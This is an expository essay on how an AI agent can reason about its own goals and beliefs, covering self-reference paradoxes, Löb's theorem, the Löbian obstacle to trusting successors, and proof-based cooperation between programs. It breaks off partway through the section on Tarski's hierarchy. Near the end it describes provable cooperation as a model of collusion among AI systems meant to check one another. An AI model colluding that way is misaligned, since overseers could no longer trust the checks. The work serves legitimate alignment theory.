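# Should an AI reason about its own goals on one level or across a hierarchy of levels?

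## Why reasoning about oneself leads to paradox

A sentence is self-referential when it makes a claim about itself, either directly or through other sentences. The standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which historians often credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. If the sentence is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true, because that is what it claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) sorts most paradoxes of this kind into those about truth, those about sets and those about knowledge, and finds nearly the same structure in all of them. These paradoxes matter for the theory of artificial agents because an agent that reasons about its own beliefs and goals needs a language that can refer to them, and such a language usually lets the agent construct sentences similar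 to the liar sentence.

Logicians have three main remedies for these paradoxes. Alfred Tarski arranged languages in a hierarchy, in which each level can be used to talk only about lower ones. Saul Kripke kept a single level and left some sentences without a truth value. The revision theory, which goes back to Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger, also keeps a single level but re-evaluates its sentences in stages. Each remedy can serve as a model of how an agent should judge its own beliefs and objectives, across many levels in Tarski's case and on one level in the other two. All three models assume a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, and none describes how present language models work internally.

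### An agent that can find fault with itself

A common idealisation treats an agent as a store of sentences and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, describes a robot among coloured blocks whose store holds sentences such as "the black block is on the floor". Someone adds a striped block without telling the robot, then asks it to put the striped block on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but to do that it has to recognise that it does not know. It therefore needs sentences about its own store as well as about blocks.

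Goals fit the same picture if the agent stores "deliver the parcel" with a mark that makes it an objective and not a belief. (Bolander leaves goals out to keep the problem simple, but expects the same formal treatment to cover intentions and desires, so far as similar axioms govern them.) Suppose the agent should be able to consider that some of its goals are mistaken, in the sense that it would not endorse them on reflection. In symbols:

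∃x (Goal(x) ∧ ¬Endorsed(x))

The sentence "There is some x that is one of my goals and that I do not endorse" uses an *endorsement predicate*, "Endorsed", which means "I endorse objective x". Its counterpart for beliefs is a *truth predicate*, "x is true". Both apply to names of sentences, just as "has three words" applies to the name "snow is white".

"Some of my beliefs are false" has the same form. Perlis (1985), in *Languages with Self-Reference I*, uses "John has a false belief" as a test for any language in which a reasoner is to think about itself. A system in a complicated world will make mistakes, and to handle a mistake well it must identify the faulty statement and mark it as false. Deleting the statement is not enough, because the system would then have no record of the error to reason from. In Perlis's example, a reasoner that believes B, later learns not-B, and remembers having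 believed B can conclude that "all my beliefs are true" was false then and may well be false now.

An alternative to a predicate is a *modal operator*, an expression like "I know that ...", which attaches to a whole sentence and forms a new one, much as "not" does. Writing K for "I know that", the robot can express K¬K On(striped, white), which means it knows that it does not know that the striped block is on the white one. But an operator needs a sentence after it, so it cannot take a variable, and "there is some x such that I believe x and x is not true" has no translation. An agent with only operators can doubt goals that it lists one by one, but it cannot suspect more generally that some goal of its own is wrong. With a short fixed list it could write out "the first is mistaken, or the second is mistaken, or ...", but this fails as soon as the list can grow, or belongs to someone else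 and is partly unknown, so general self-criticism needs a predicate.

### The liar in formal dress

What should a truth predicate obey? The obvious rule is the *T-schema*: for every sentence φ,

True("φ") ↔ φ

so that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. It looks like little more than an explanation of the word "true".

Trouble needs one more ingredient, which is a way to make a sentence about itself in a formal language that has no word like "this". Kurt Gödel supplied it by giving every expression a number, so that statements about numbers can double as statements about expressions. The result is the *diagonal lemma*: for any property γ that the language can express, there is a sentence β such that arithmetic proves

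β ↔ γ("β")

The construction takes a formula with one blank and fills the blank with the formula's own name. This operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can describe it. Let α(x) be the formula "the result of filling x's blank with x's own name has property γ", and let β be α("α"). Then β amounts to the claim that the sentence you get by filling α's blank with α's name has γ. That sentence is β, so β amounts to the claim that β itself has γ. Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without mathematical induction, is enough for this.

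Choose "is not true" as the property, and write λ for the resulting sentence.

1. λ ↔ ¬True("λ"), by the diagonal lemma.
2. True("λ") ↔ λ, by the T-schema.
3. True("λ") ↔ ¬True("λ"), from 1 and 2.

Line 3 is a contradiction. This is one form of *Tarski's undefinability theorem*: no consistent theory in classical logic that contains arithmetic has a predicate satisfying the T-schema for every sentence of its own language. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that has derived line 3 can also derive both that it has delivered the parcel and that it has not.

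The theorem allows self-reference. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) stresses that a classical language can describe its own grammar, and that a richer language can define truth for a poorer one. But a classical language cannot contain its own truth predicate, because each of its predicates must be either true or false of any given thing.

### Weaker principles fail too

The T-schema, as a principle about knowledge, describes an agent that knows all truths and nothing but truths. Bolander remarks that few people in artificial intelligence minded giving up that ideal. They were more worried by the results of Richard Montague, David Kaplan and Richmond Thomason, which start from assumptions that look like minimum requirements.

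Montague (1963) proved that any theory containing arithmetic is inconsistent if it has a predicate K(x), "I know x", that satisfies two principles. *Factivity* is one half of the T-schema, K("φ") → φ for every sentence φ. *Necessitation* is the rule that whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves K("φ"). This is much weaker than a claim to know every truth, because it covers only what the agent has proved outright, not what it assumes for the sake of argument. The proof below is close to one in Perlis's *Languages with Self-Reference II* (1988). The diagonal lemma provides a *knower sentence* β, which is equivalent to the claim that the agent does not know β.

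1. β ↔ ¬K("β"), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K("β") → β, by factivity.
3. K("β") → ¬K("β"), from 1 and 2.
4. ¬K("β"), from 3, since K("β") would refute itself.
5. β, from 1 and 4.
6. K("β"), by necessitation applied to line 5.
7. Contradiction, from 4 and 6.

There is no problem up to line 5. The agent does not know β, which makes β true. A second agent could know β without contradiction, because β concerns only what the first agent knows. The contradiction arises when the first agent follows its own proof and so comes to know β.

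Kaplan and Montague had reached a similar result in 1960 without the rule of necessitation. Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, states it as the inconsistency of arithmetic with the following assumptions:

- factivity;
- the agent knows each instance of factivity, that is, K("K("φ") → φ");
- if arithmetic proves φ → ψ and the agent knows φ, then it knows ψ.

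The same β shows why. Arithmetic alone proves (K("β") → β) → β. For suppose K("β") → β. If the agent knew β, β would be true, and then the agent would not know it. So it does not know β, which is what β amounts to. Now the second assumption gives the agent knowledge of K("β") → β, and the third gives it knowledge of β. By factivity β is true, so the agent does not know β. (Kaplan and Montague themselves used a slightly different sentence, equivalent to the claim that its own negation is known.)

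One might retreat from knowledge to belief, since beliefs may be false and factivity then lapses. Thomason's result of 1980 closes off much of that retreat. Suppose that an agent

- believes arithmetic and every logically valid sentence;
- believes ψ whenever it believes both φ → ψ and φ;
- believes that it believes φ whenever it believes φ;
- believes, for each φ, that if it believes φ then φ.

Then the agent believes every sentence. The argument is the previous one, applied to the agent's own beliefs. Here β is equivalent to "I do not believe β". The agent believes that if it believes β then β, and it believes the arithmetic leading from there to β, so it believes β. By the third condition, it believes that it believes β. But by the equivalence, it also believes that it does not believe β. From these two contradictory beliefs it can infer any sentence. The agent's beliefs are therefore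 inconsistent, although an outside observer can describe them without contradiction.

The fourth condition seems to cause the paradox. It is a form of self-trust, and Löb's theorem shows how little self-trust a proof-based agent can have. But Bolander proves that dropping this condition is not enough, because perfect introspection also leads to contradiction. The proof concerns an agent that believes arithmetic, draws the consequences of its beliefs, and never believes both a sentence and its negation. The agent also has perfect introspection, meaning that when it believes something, it believes that it does, and when it does not believe something, it believes that it does not. The proof does not assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, or that the agent thinks they are. If the agent believed β, it would believe both that it believes β and that it does not, which the assumptions exclude.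 So it does not believe β. By introspection, it believes that it does not believe β. This is equivalent to β, so the agent does believe β, which is a contradiction.

Researchers disagree about which assumption to give up. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, keeps all three Kaplan–Montague principles and attributes the paradox to classical logic. Gorbow keeps classical logic and uses a separate truth predicate to express that knowledge requires truth. Perlis suspects a confusion about time. If an agent has exactly two beliefs, A and B, and comes to believe that it has exactly two, it now has three and the new belief is false. This self-description was true until the agent adopted it, so there is no paradox. Perlis thinks the Montague and Thomason principles run a similar risk because they give the agent a belief about all of its beliefs, including that belief itself. Actual reflection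 happens in layers, each looking back at an earlier state. This is a reason to take hierarchies and stages seriously, but it falls well short of showing that one level can never work. Perlis says an explicit hierarchy deserves attention but keeps to single-level theories.

An agent with goals faces a further problem because it will want one predicate for belief and another for endorsement. Petzolt (2008) observes in *A Paradox Remains* that theories of two such notions are often inconsistent when combined, even when each is consistent by itself. Checking each predicate separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the two are consistent together.

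### Do operators escape?

Many researchers took Montague's theorem as a reason to return to operators. The operator versions of factivity and necessitation are consistent, and standard modal logics contain both. Perlis replies that the comparison is unfair. The operator language avoids paradox because it cannot construct β, and it loses that protection once its expressive power is comparable to the predicate language's.

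The means in question is substitution, the ability to talk about what a sentence becomes when one part replaces another. Perlis considers an operator Sub(P, Q, A), equivalent to the sentence you get from P by putting Q in place of every occurrence of A except the last. Pick any sentence P at all and look at this:

Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

Carrying out the instruction means replacing the first two P's in the first argument, ¬Sub(P, P, P), with ¬Sub(P, P, P) itself. The result is the original sentence with "not" in front, so the sentence is equivalent to its own negation. This derivation uses no principle about knowledge.

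A defender of operators can fairly object that Sub is a disguised truth predicate, because it both forms the new sentence and asserts it. Perlis answers this objection with a second theorem. It adds a truth predicate with a weakened T-schema, which is consistent on its own, to a modal logic in which "know" is an operator obeying factivity, closure under inference and necessitation. The combination is again inconsistent. Grim's *Operators in the paradox of the knower* (1993) likewise argues that turning predicates into operators does not by itself avoid the paradox.

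How much this matters depends on whether an agent needs substitution. Perlis thinks it does, and gives the example of a system that calls someone "Mr. Smith" but cannot understand the question of why it didn't say "John". An agent that never discusses its own wording can keep its operators and stay consistent. But an agent that audits its goals has to generalise over them and compare them with altered versions, and these are more or less the abilities that the operator language left out.

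### Self-reference by accident

All of these proofs use λ or β. Bolander sees no particularly good reason for an agent to reason about such pathological sentences, but ignoring them is difficult because an agent can produce one without trying to.

The robot and its striped block are a case in point. Having noticed its ignorance, the robot stores the natural thing, "I know nothing about a striped block". In symbols, it knows the sentence φ:

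∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬K(x))

Suppose that a sentence is about a block when the block's name occurs in it. Then φ, which says that the robot knows no sentence about the striped block, is itself about the striped block. If the robot knows φ, then by factivity φ is true, so the robot does not know φ, which is a contradiction. Bolander notes that a more careful definition of "about" repairs this example. But the original definition was reasonable enough, and the contradiction arose without anyone trying to construct a liar paradox.

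Other cases depend on facts that no redefinition can control. In Kripke's example, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally one would check this by going through the assertions. But suppose Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, and Nixon's assertions divide evenly between true and false apart from one, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones's remark is true, Nixon's extra assertion is true, so the false ones are not a majority and the remark is false. If the remark is false, the extra assertion is false too, so the false ones are a majority and the remark is true. Neither man has said anything ill-formed or odd. Kripke concludes that no test of a sentence's grammar or meaning can identify the paradoxical ones, because the paradox depends on what else people happen to have said. Even specialists can miss it. Bertrand Russell reportedly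 asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and thought Moore's "no" was the only falsehood Moore had ever uttered. If all Moore's other statements were true, that "no" was paradoxical.

Reasoning about goals can become paradoxical through the same kind of bad luck. Suppose an agent defers to a reviewer on objectives that are not in its order book. It disowns every such objective that the reviewer rejects and endorses the rest. The reviewer, wary of unauthorised projects, rejects every unlisted objective that the agent endorses, and no others. Both policies are defensible, and they never interact as long as every objective is in the order book. But when an unlisted objective turns up, the agent endorses it if and only if the reviewer does not reject it, and therefore if and only if the agent does not endorse it, which is a contradiction. The agent's rule does not refer to itself,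 but it becomes circular because the reviewer's rule depends on what the agent endorses.

Gödel's construction also produces self-referential sentences, and it does not depend on unlucky circumstances. Any agent that can do elementary arithmetic can form the sentences that the diagonal lemma describes, which in Kripke's judgement makes them as legitimate as arithmetic itself.

### Four goals and three questions

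A small hypothetical example lets us compare the remedies. A delivery agent has four goals, and its standards specify when it endorses each one.

| Goal | The agent endorses it if and only if | Verdicts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| g1: deliver the parcel | the order book lists it, which it does | yes |
| g2 | the agent endorses g1 | yes |
| g3 | the agent endorses g3 | yes or no |
| g4 | the agent does not endorse g4 | none |

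The verdict on g1 depends on a fact outside the agent's opinions, and the verdict on g2 follows from the verdict on g1. The condition for g3 is satisfied whether or not the agent endorses g3, and nothing else settles the matter, so g3 is a *self-certifying* goal. It corresponds to the "truth-teller", the sentence "This sentence is true", which can be called true or false without contradiction. The goal g4 is *self-defeating* and corresponds to the liar, the sentence "This sentence is false". Because of g4, no assignment of yes or no to all four goals meets the agent's standards.

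The parallel with truth is limited because the meaning of "true" seems to require the T-schema, whereas a designer chose the conditions in the table and could change them. The designer could remove g4, for example. That kind of fix helps when the loop is visible in a single line, but it helps less when the loop arises from two policies and an unexpected objective, as with the reviewer. A model of self-judgement should cover what the agent should do in such cases.

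Three questions apply to any such model. The first is what the agent can say about itself. An agent that can stay consistent only by giving up the statement "some of my goals are mistaken" has lost something important. The second is whether the agent can trust the conclusions and choices that it, or a later version of it, will reach by its present methods. Thomason's theorem already shows that a blanket "whatever I believe is so" can make an agent's beliefs inconsistent. The third is whether the agent's goals survive its own reflection. g1 should survive easily. It is less clear what reflection ought to do with g3, because g3 passes every test the agent sets for it, but rejecting g3 would have passed those tests equally well.

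## What it means for an agent to trust itself

An agent about to replace its own software needs to know how far it can rely on both its current reasoning and the reasoning that will replace it. Both kinds of reliance are called "self-trust", but the term covers at least four attitudes, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

### Four attitudes with one name

Suppose the delivery agent reasons in a formal theory T that contains Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □φ for "T proves φ" and ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The agent might believe that T is *consistent*, which is the statement ¬□⊥. Or it might believe that T is *sound*, so that whatever T proves is so. Without a truth predicate it cannot put this belief into one sentence, and needs a separate statement for every φ:

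□φ → φ

These statements make up the *soundness schema*. Soundness implies consistency, because the instance for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥. But a consistent theory can still be unsound. For example, if you add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, the new theory is consistent (assuming that PA is), although the axiom is false. An agent that reasoned in this theory would never contradict itself, but it would believe that a proof of 0 = 1 exists in PA.

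The other two attitudes are preferences. The agent may prefer not to modify its successor, and it may want its goals to persist. Neither requires an opinion about T. An agent may leave its successor alone simply because a rewrite would take an afternoon away from deliveries. It may want to replace the way it reasons because it wants every later version of itself to care about the parcel. Conversely, an agent with complete confidence in its reasoning may have the goal of adopting different goals at the end of the month.

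An agent is *reflectively stable* if its own standards give it no reason to change those standards or its goals. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) uses a related notion for chains of agents. A set of properties *tiles* if, whenever predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. Demski regards self-trust as the bottleneck. An agent that cares about the parcel will keep its present methods only if it expects them to deliver the parcel, so a preference about successors usually rests on a belief about reasoning.

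The *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that trusting a successor must not require predicting what it will do. A successor is easy to trust if you can work out everything it will do, but there is little point in building one like that. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this kind of trust to planning a drive through a new city, where you choose the route but leave the individual steps to your later self. They point out that standard Bayesian decision theory can hardly express the idea, because it assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it effectively knows what that self will do.

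### Löb's theorem

How much can an agent prove about the soundness of its own theory? Martin Löb settled this in 1955, and the argument needs only three facts about provability, known as the provability conditions:

- (P1) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (P2) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (P3) T proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof is a finite object that can be checked line by line in arithmetic. P2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. P3 is P1 carried out inside the theory.

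*Löb's theorem*: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

For the proof, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from 1 by P1.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from 2 by two uses of P2.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by P3.
5. □ψ → □φ, from 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, by assumption.
7. □ψ → φ, from 5 and 6.
8. ψ, from 1 and 7.
9. □ψ, from 8 by P1.
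10. φ, from 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 5 hold for any φ whatever. The assumption enters only at line 6, and from there the conclusion follows quickly.

If φ is ⊥, the assumption becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses T's consistency, and the conclusion becomes ⊥. The result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that if T proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time, to show how odd the general result is. A theory that proved "If the hypothesis is provable, then it is true" would also prove the hypothesis itself, even though the conditional seems safe to assert without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis were false, the theory would have proved something false.

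An agent can therefore prove □φ → φ only for those φ that it can already prove, so the assurance adds nothing. Giving the agent the whole soundness schema as extra axioms doesn't help, because the agent then reasons in a larger theory, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory too.

### The Löbian obstacle

This was a familiar fact about formal theories long before anyone connected it with self-modifying machines. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made the connection in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an agent that acts only on proof. Applied to the delivery agent, the rule is:

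Do a only if T proves "if I do a, then my goal G is met".

One thing the agent could do is install a successor with the same theory, the same goal and the same rule. By its own rule, it may do so only if it can prove that whatever the successor does will serve G. (Take it as given that a successor that does nothing spoils nothing.) The natural argument runs as follows, for an arbitrary action b:

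1. If the successor does b, then T proves "if the successor does b, then G". The agent can read this off the successor's code.
2. If T proves "if the successor does b, then G", then it is so: if the successor does b, then G.
3. Therefore, if the successor does b, then G.

Step 2 is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove step 2 only for those actions b for which it can already prove step 3 directly. It can approve a successor if it has checked each of the successor's possible actions in advance, but that violates the Vingean principle. It cannot approve a successor just because the successor reasons in exactly the same way. This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

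This is uncomfortable because nothing is wrong with the successor. The designers, who believe that T is sound, can see that the replacement would be harmless, but the agent cannot draw that conclusion from the same code.

The trouble can arise even when an agent isn't building a new one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that uses an assistant to prove theorems in T. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence that would allow the machine to act. The machine then knows only that the sentence is provable, so it has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. The machine can face the same problem with its own reasoning if it has a short proof that some astronomically long proof exists.

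An obvious fix is to let a proof of □φ license whatever a proof of φ licenses. Weaver agrees that this works for the assistant, but gives two cases where it doesn't help. In the first, the machine proves "φ or □φ". Either way, φ should hold, but the machine may be unable to prove φ, □φ, or φ with any larger number of boxes in front. In the second, the licence is a general statement, "for all n, A(n)", and the machine has proved that it can prove every instance. No consistent theory of the relevant kind can always infer the general statement from this. To see why, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T". T can show that it proves every instance: either n codes no such proof, which a finite check confirms, or it does code one, and then T proves everything. Inferring the general statement would therefore give T a proof of its own consistency.

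The machine cannot safely ignore the boxes and treat □φ as φ wherever it occurs. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

Agents can also trust themselves too readily. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the Löbian obstacle alongside the *procrastination paradox*, which affects agents that trust their future selves without a reason. Such an agent sees that the parcel will arrive if it makes the delivery today or if its later self does so another day. It trusts its later self, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never delivers the parcel. A satisfactory account of self-trust has to let an agent trust its successor without allowing this endless delay.

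### Why this is not the liar again

A remedy for the liar paradox need not remove the Löbian obstacle, even though Löb's proof also uses a self-referential sentence. The liar shows that a predicate with certain properties cannot exist in a classical language. Arithmetic can define provability without paradox, because "T proves φ" means that some number codes a proof of φ. The provability counterpart of the liar is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. If T is consistent, T does not prove this sentence, and the sentence is true.

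The self-certifying case shows the difference even better. Nothing settles the truth-teller or the goal g3, but T proves a sentence H that asserts its own provability. Because H is equivalent to □H, T proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves H. Löb proved the theorem in answer to Leon Henkin's question about such sentences.

A truth predicate helps the agent state its trust in a single sentence, and may let it prove that its original theory is sound. But the successor will use the predicate too, so the agent must also trust the enlarged theory. Weaver points out that, by Löb's theorem, no consistent enlargement T⁺ of T allows the step from "T⁺ proves φ" to φ in general. This holds even if the truth predicate partly applies to itself, as Kripke's does. The choice between a single level and a hierarchy therefore affects what an agent can say about its reliability, but neither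 choice removes the obstacle by itself.

### What each way out gives up

The obstacle arises only when four requirements hold together: the successor reasons in a theory as strong as the agent's own, the agent acts only on proof, it does not check each of the successor's actions, and it must infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable. Anyone who wants the agent to approve its successor has to relax one of these requirements.

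Trusting only a weaker successor gives up equality of strength, and later constructions that avoid this loss put conditions on the trust instead. Weaver starts from classical arithmetic and keeps proof, but drops the step from proof to truth. He adds a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The predicate obeys *capture*, φ → Assertible("φ"), but not *release*, Assertible("φ") → φ. Weaver leaves out release because accepting it would mean accepting all justifications as sound at once, including those that use release itself. The logic must also drop the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, because justifications that refer to one another may leave some of these statements without a settled truth value.

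With these restrictions, the sentence L, which says that L is not assertible, leads to no contradiction. If L were true, capture would make it assertible, which L denies. So L is false, and by capture "not L" is assertible. Deriving a contradiction from here would require release, which would imply that L, being false, is not assertible. But that is what L says, so L would also be true.

In return, the enlarged theory proves that everything it proves is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. If the designers let the agent act whenever it proves that a licensing sentence is assertible, the agent can act in both of Weaver's difficult cases. In the first, both branches of "φ or □φ" lead to "φ is assertible". In the second, "every instance is provable" implies that every instance is assertible, and one of the axioms then makes the general statement assertible. Weaver also proves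 that, if the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, nor that such a sentence is assertible, nor that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on to any depth. The depth matters for successors, since each generation that relies on the next adds a layer. This is a real gain, but the agent itself never infers φ from "φ is assertible", so part of the trust now rests on the designers' rule for when to act instead of the agent's theory.

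A more radical option is to give up proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses heuristic estimators, procedures that revise a numerical estimate as they receive arguments. Suppose an estimator receives an argument that there *exists* an argument that some quantity X is large. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X without anyone producing the second argument. Löb's theorem and related results do not seem to rule this out, because every estimate remains open to revision. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove its own consistency (if it is consistent), but it can prove that every finite set of its axioms has a consistency proof in ZFC. An estimator could treat this as evidence that ZFC is consistent, and withdraw the estimate if a contradiction turned up. No theorem yet guarantees that such an estimator exists.

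Agents that maximise expected utility relax the same requirement, since they need good odds rather than certainty. In the comments under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports having lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic tiling results look strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski also thinks that proving a safety property of every action is a worse plan than proving properties of the whole system. That seems right as a judgement about which research to pursue. But the obstacle remains for an agent that does demand proof, and someone might well want an agent to demand proof before it rewrites itself.

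### Logics of knowledge and belief

Löb's proof works for any operator □ that obeys P1 to P3, not just provability, provided that the language contains the sentence ψ. If □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes", then P1 is necessitation, P2 is closure under inference, and P3 is positive introspection, which says that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. These are standard assumptions in the modal logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model reasoners.

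*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines the problems that arise when an agent can form reflective sentences, such as "I do not believe this". All the logics below are consistent without such sentences. The last column shows what happens when they are added.

| Logic | Models | Assumptions that matter | Result with reflective sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | knowledge | knowledge is true; positive introspection | the agent knows every sentence |
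| S5 | knowledge | knowledge is true; an agent that does not know something knows that it does not | positive introspection follows, and then the same result |
| KD45 | belief | no contradictory beliefs; introspection in both directions | the agent believes a contradiction |
| Kraus and Lehmann's system | both | as in S5 for knowledge; no contradictory beliefs; agents know what they believe | both failures |

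S4 and S5 include the principle that knowledge is true, which is the premise Löb's theorem requires, so "the agent knows φ" follows for every φ. Bolander had already shown that the perfectly introspective believer described by KD45 is impossible, and Löb's theorem gives another way to prove it. KD45 rules out belief in ⊥, so it proves "if I believe ⊥, then ⊥". By necessitation the agent believes that conditional, and by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥.

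A defender could ban reflective sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people reason with them easily and that game theorists use them on purpose. For example, "it is common knowledge that φ" amounts to "φ, and everyone knows that this is common knowledge". A defender could also drop the principle that knowledge is true, but Ahrenbach finds this too far from what philosophers have always meant by "knowledge".

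The two replacement logics drop introspection instead. In both, knowledge is still true and still entails belief, and beliefs still never contradict each other, but an agent may know something without knowing that it does, and believe something without believing that it does. Each logic also limits what the agent may believe. In the logic of *reasonable belief*, an agent believes φ only if its knowing φ is consistent with its beliefs. The weaker logic of *supported belief* requires only that its knowing φ be consistent with its knowledge. Both logics are "Löb-safe" in the sense that neither yields Löb's theorem.

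However, both are still vulnerable to some reflective sentences. They keep factivity and necessitation for knowledge, which is all Montague's proof requires, so a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this" still produces a contradiction. The belief version also fails, given a sentence β equivalent to "I do not believe β".

1. If the agent knew β, then β would be true, and the agent would also believe β, which β denies. So the agent does not know β.
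2. By necessitation, the agent knows that it does not know β, and therefore believes it too.
3. So neither its beliefs nor its knowledge leave open that it knows β. Under either limit, it does not believe β.
4. This is what β claims, so the logic has proved β, and by necessitation the agent knows β. That contradicts line 1.

Giving up introspection is a considerable loss for an agent meant to audit its own beliefs and goals, and here it protects against only one theorem. A logic has to weaken something other than introspection to survive the addition of β.

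### When the theorem helps

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Now suppose the players are programs that read each other's source code before they move. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains one such program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program seems to wait for a proof that the other cooperates.

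Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates, so φ holds. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both FairBots cooperate. No program exploits FairBot, as long as PA proves only truths about what programs do.

The self-modifying agent wanted the conditional □φ → φ as a general assurance about its own theory, but could not have it. Here the same conditional holds for two programs because of how their programmer wrote them, and the theorem then implies that they cooperate.

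FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k symbols. It covers DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which gives up after k symbols and still cooperates with itself if k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem, and notes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would let designers calculate a sufficient k, rather than know only that one exists.

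In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalized this theory in the proof checker Lean and settled a case that earlier researchers had left open, CupodBot against DupocBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Against DupocBot, it cooperates and DupocBot defects, at every k. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, and the same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's. The two programs must therefore play opposite moves, and since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

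Self-fulfilling proofs of this kind do not work when one program depends on another's *failure* to find a proof. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that it defects, and otherwise defects. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and make the proved statement false. So it defects, and the statement "this program defects" is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. Proving that a search has failed can thus take a longer proof than the search allowed. An older program, PrudentBot, also checks that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. When the opponent searches for proofs in PA, this check requires proving that a search in PA fails, which PA cannot do without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore has to run the check in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The limit on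 self-trust thus returns when cooperation depends on what others cannot prove.

Demski hopes to replace Löb's theorem in this role with Payor's Lemma: if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. The proof needs neither a self-referential sentence nor P3. Since φ implies □φ → φ, T proves □φ → □(□φ → φ) by P1 and P2. Combined with the premise, this gives □φ → φ. T then proves □(□φ → φ) by P1, and therefore φ by the premise.

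Whether such cooperation is welcome depends on who is cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs from their main library of eight. When the programs had full access to each other's code, every population ended in mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

A self-fulfilling proof can harm the agent that finds it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is worth more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let φ be "if I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing". If a proof of φ exists, the agent finds it and takes the five. Then the first half of φ is true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent does not take the ten. The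 agent's theory can prove all of this, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore takes the five, and searching for longer does not correct the mistake.

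## Hierarchies of truth and endorsement

Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate that covers every sentence of its own classical language, but a richer language can have one for a poorer language. Tarski's hierarchy repeats that step without end. The base language L₀ describes blocks, parcels and numbers. L₀ contains arithmetic, so it can name its own sentences, but it has no truth predicate. L₁ adds a predicate True₁ for the sentences of L₀, L₂ adds True₂ for the sentences of L₀ and L₁, and so on. The *level* of a sentence is the number of the first language that contains it. "The parcel is in the van" has level 0, and "'The parcel is in the van' is true₁" has level 1.

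Each predicate obeys the T-schema, but only for sentences below its own number. For every n from 1 upwards, and every φ of level lower than n:

Trueₙ("φ") ↔ φ

### Why the hierarchy is consistent

The argument goes by induction on levels. The facts make every sentence of L₀ either true or false, because its predicates describe ordinary objects and numbers. Suppose the same holds for Lₙ, and let Trueₙ₊₁ apply to exactly the true sentences of Lₙ. The old predicates keep their meanings, so every sentence of Lₙ keeps its truth value, and the new instances of the T-schema hold by construction. Since Trueₙ₊₁ is definitely true or false of each thing, the usual rules for "not", "and" and "every" give each sentence of Lₙ₊₁ a truth value as well.

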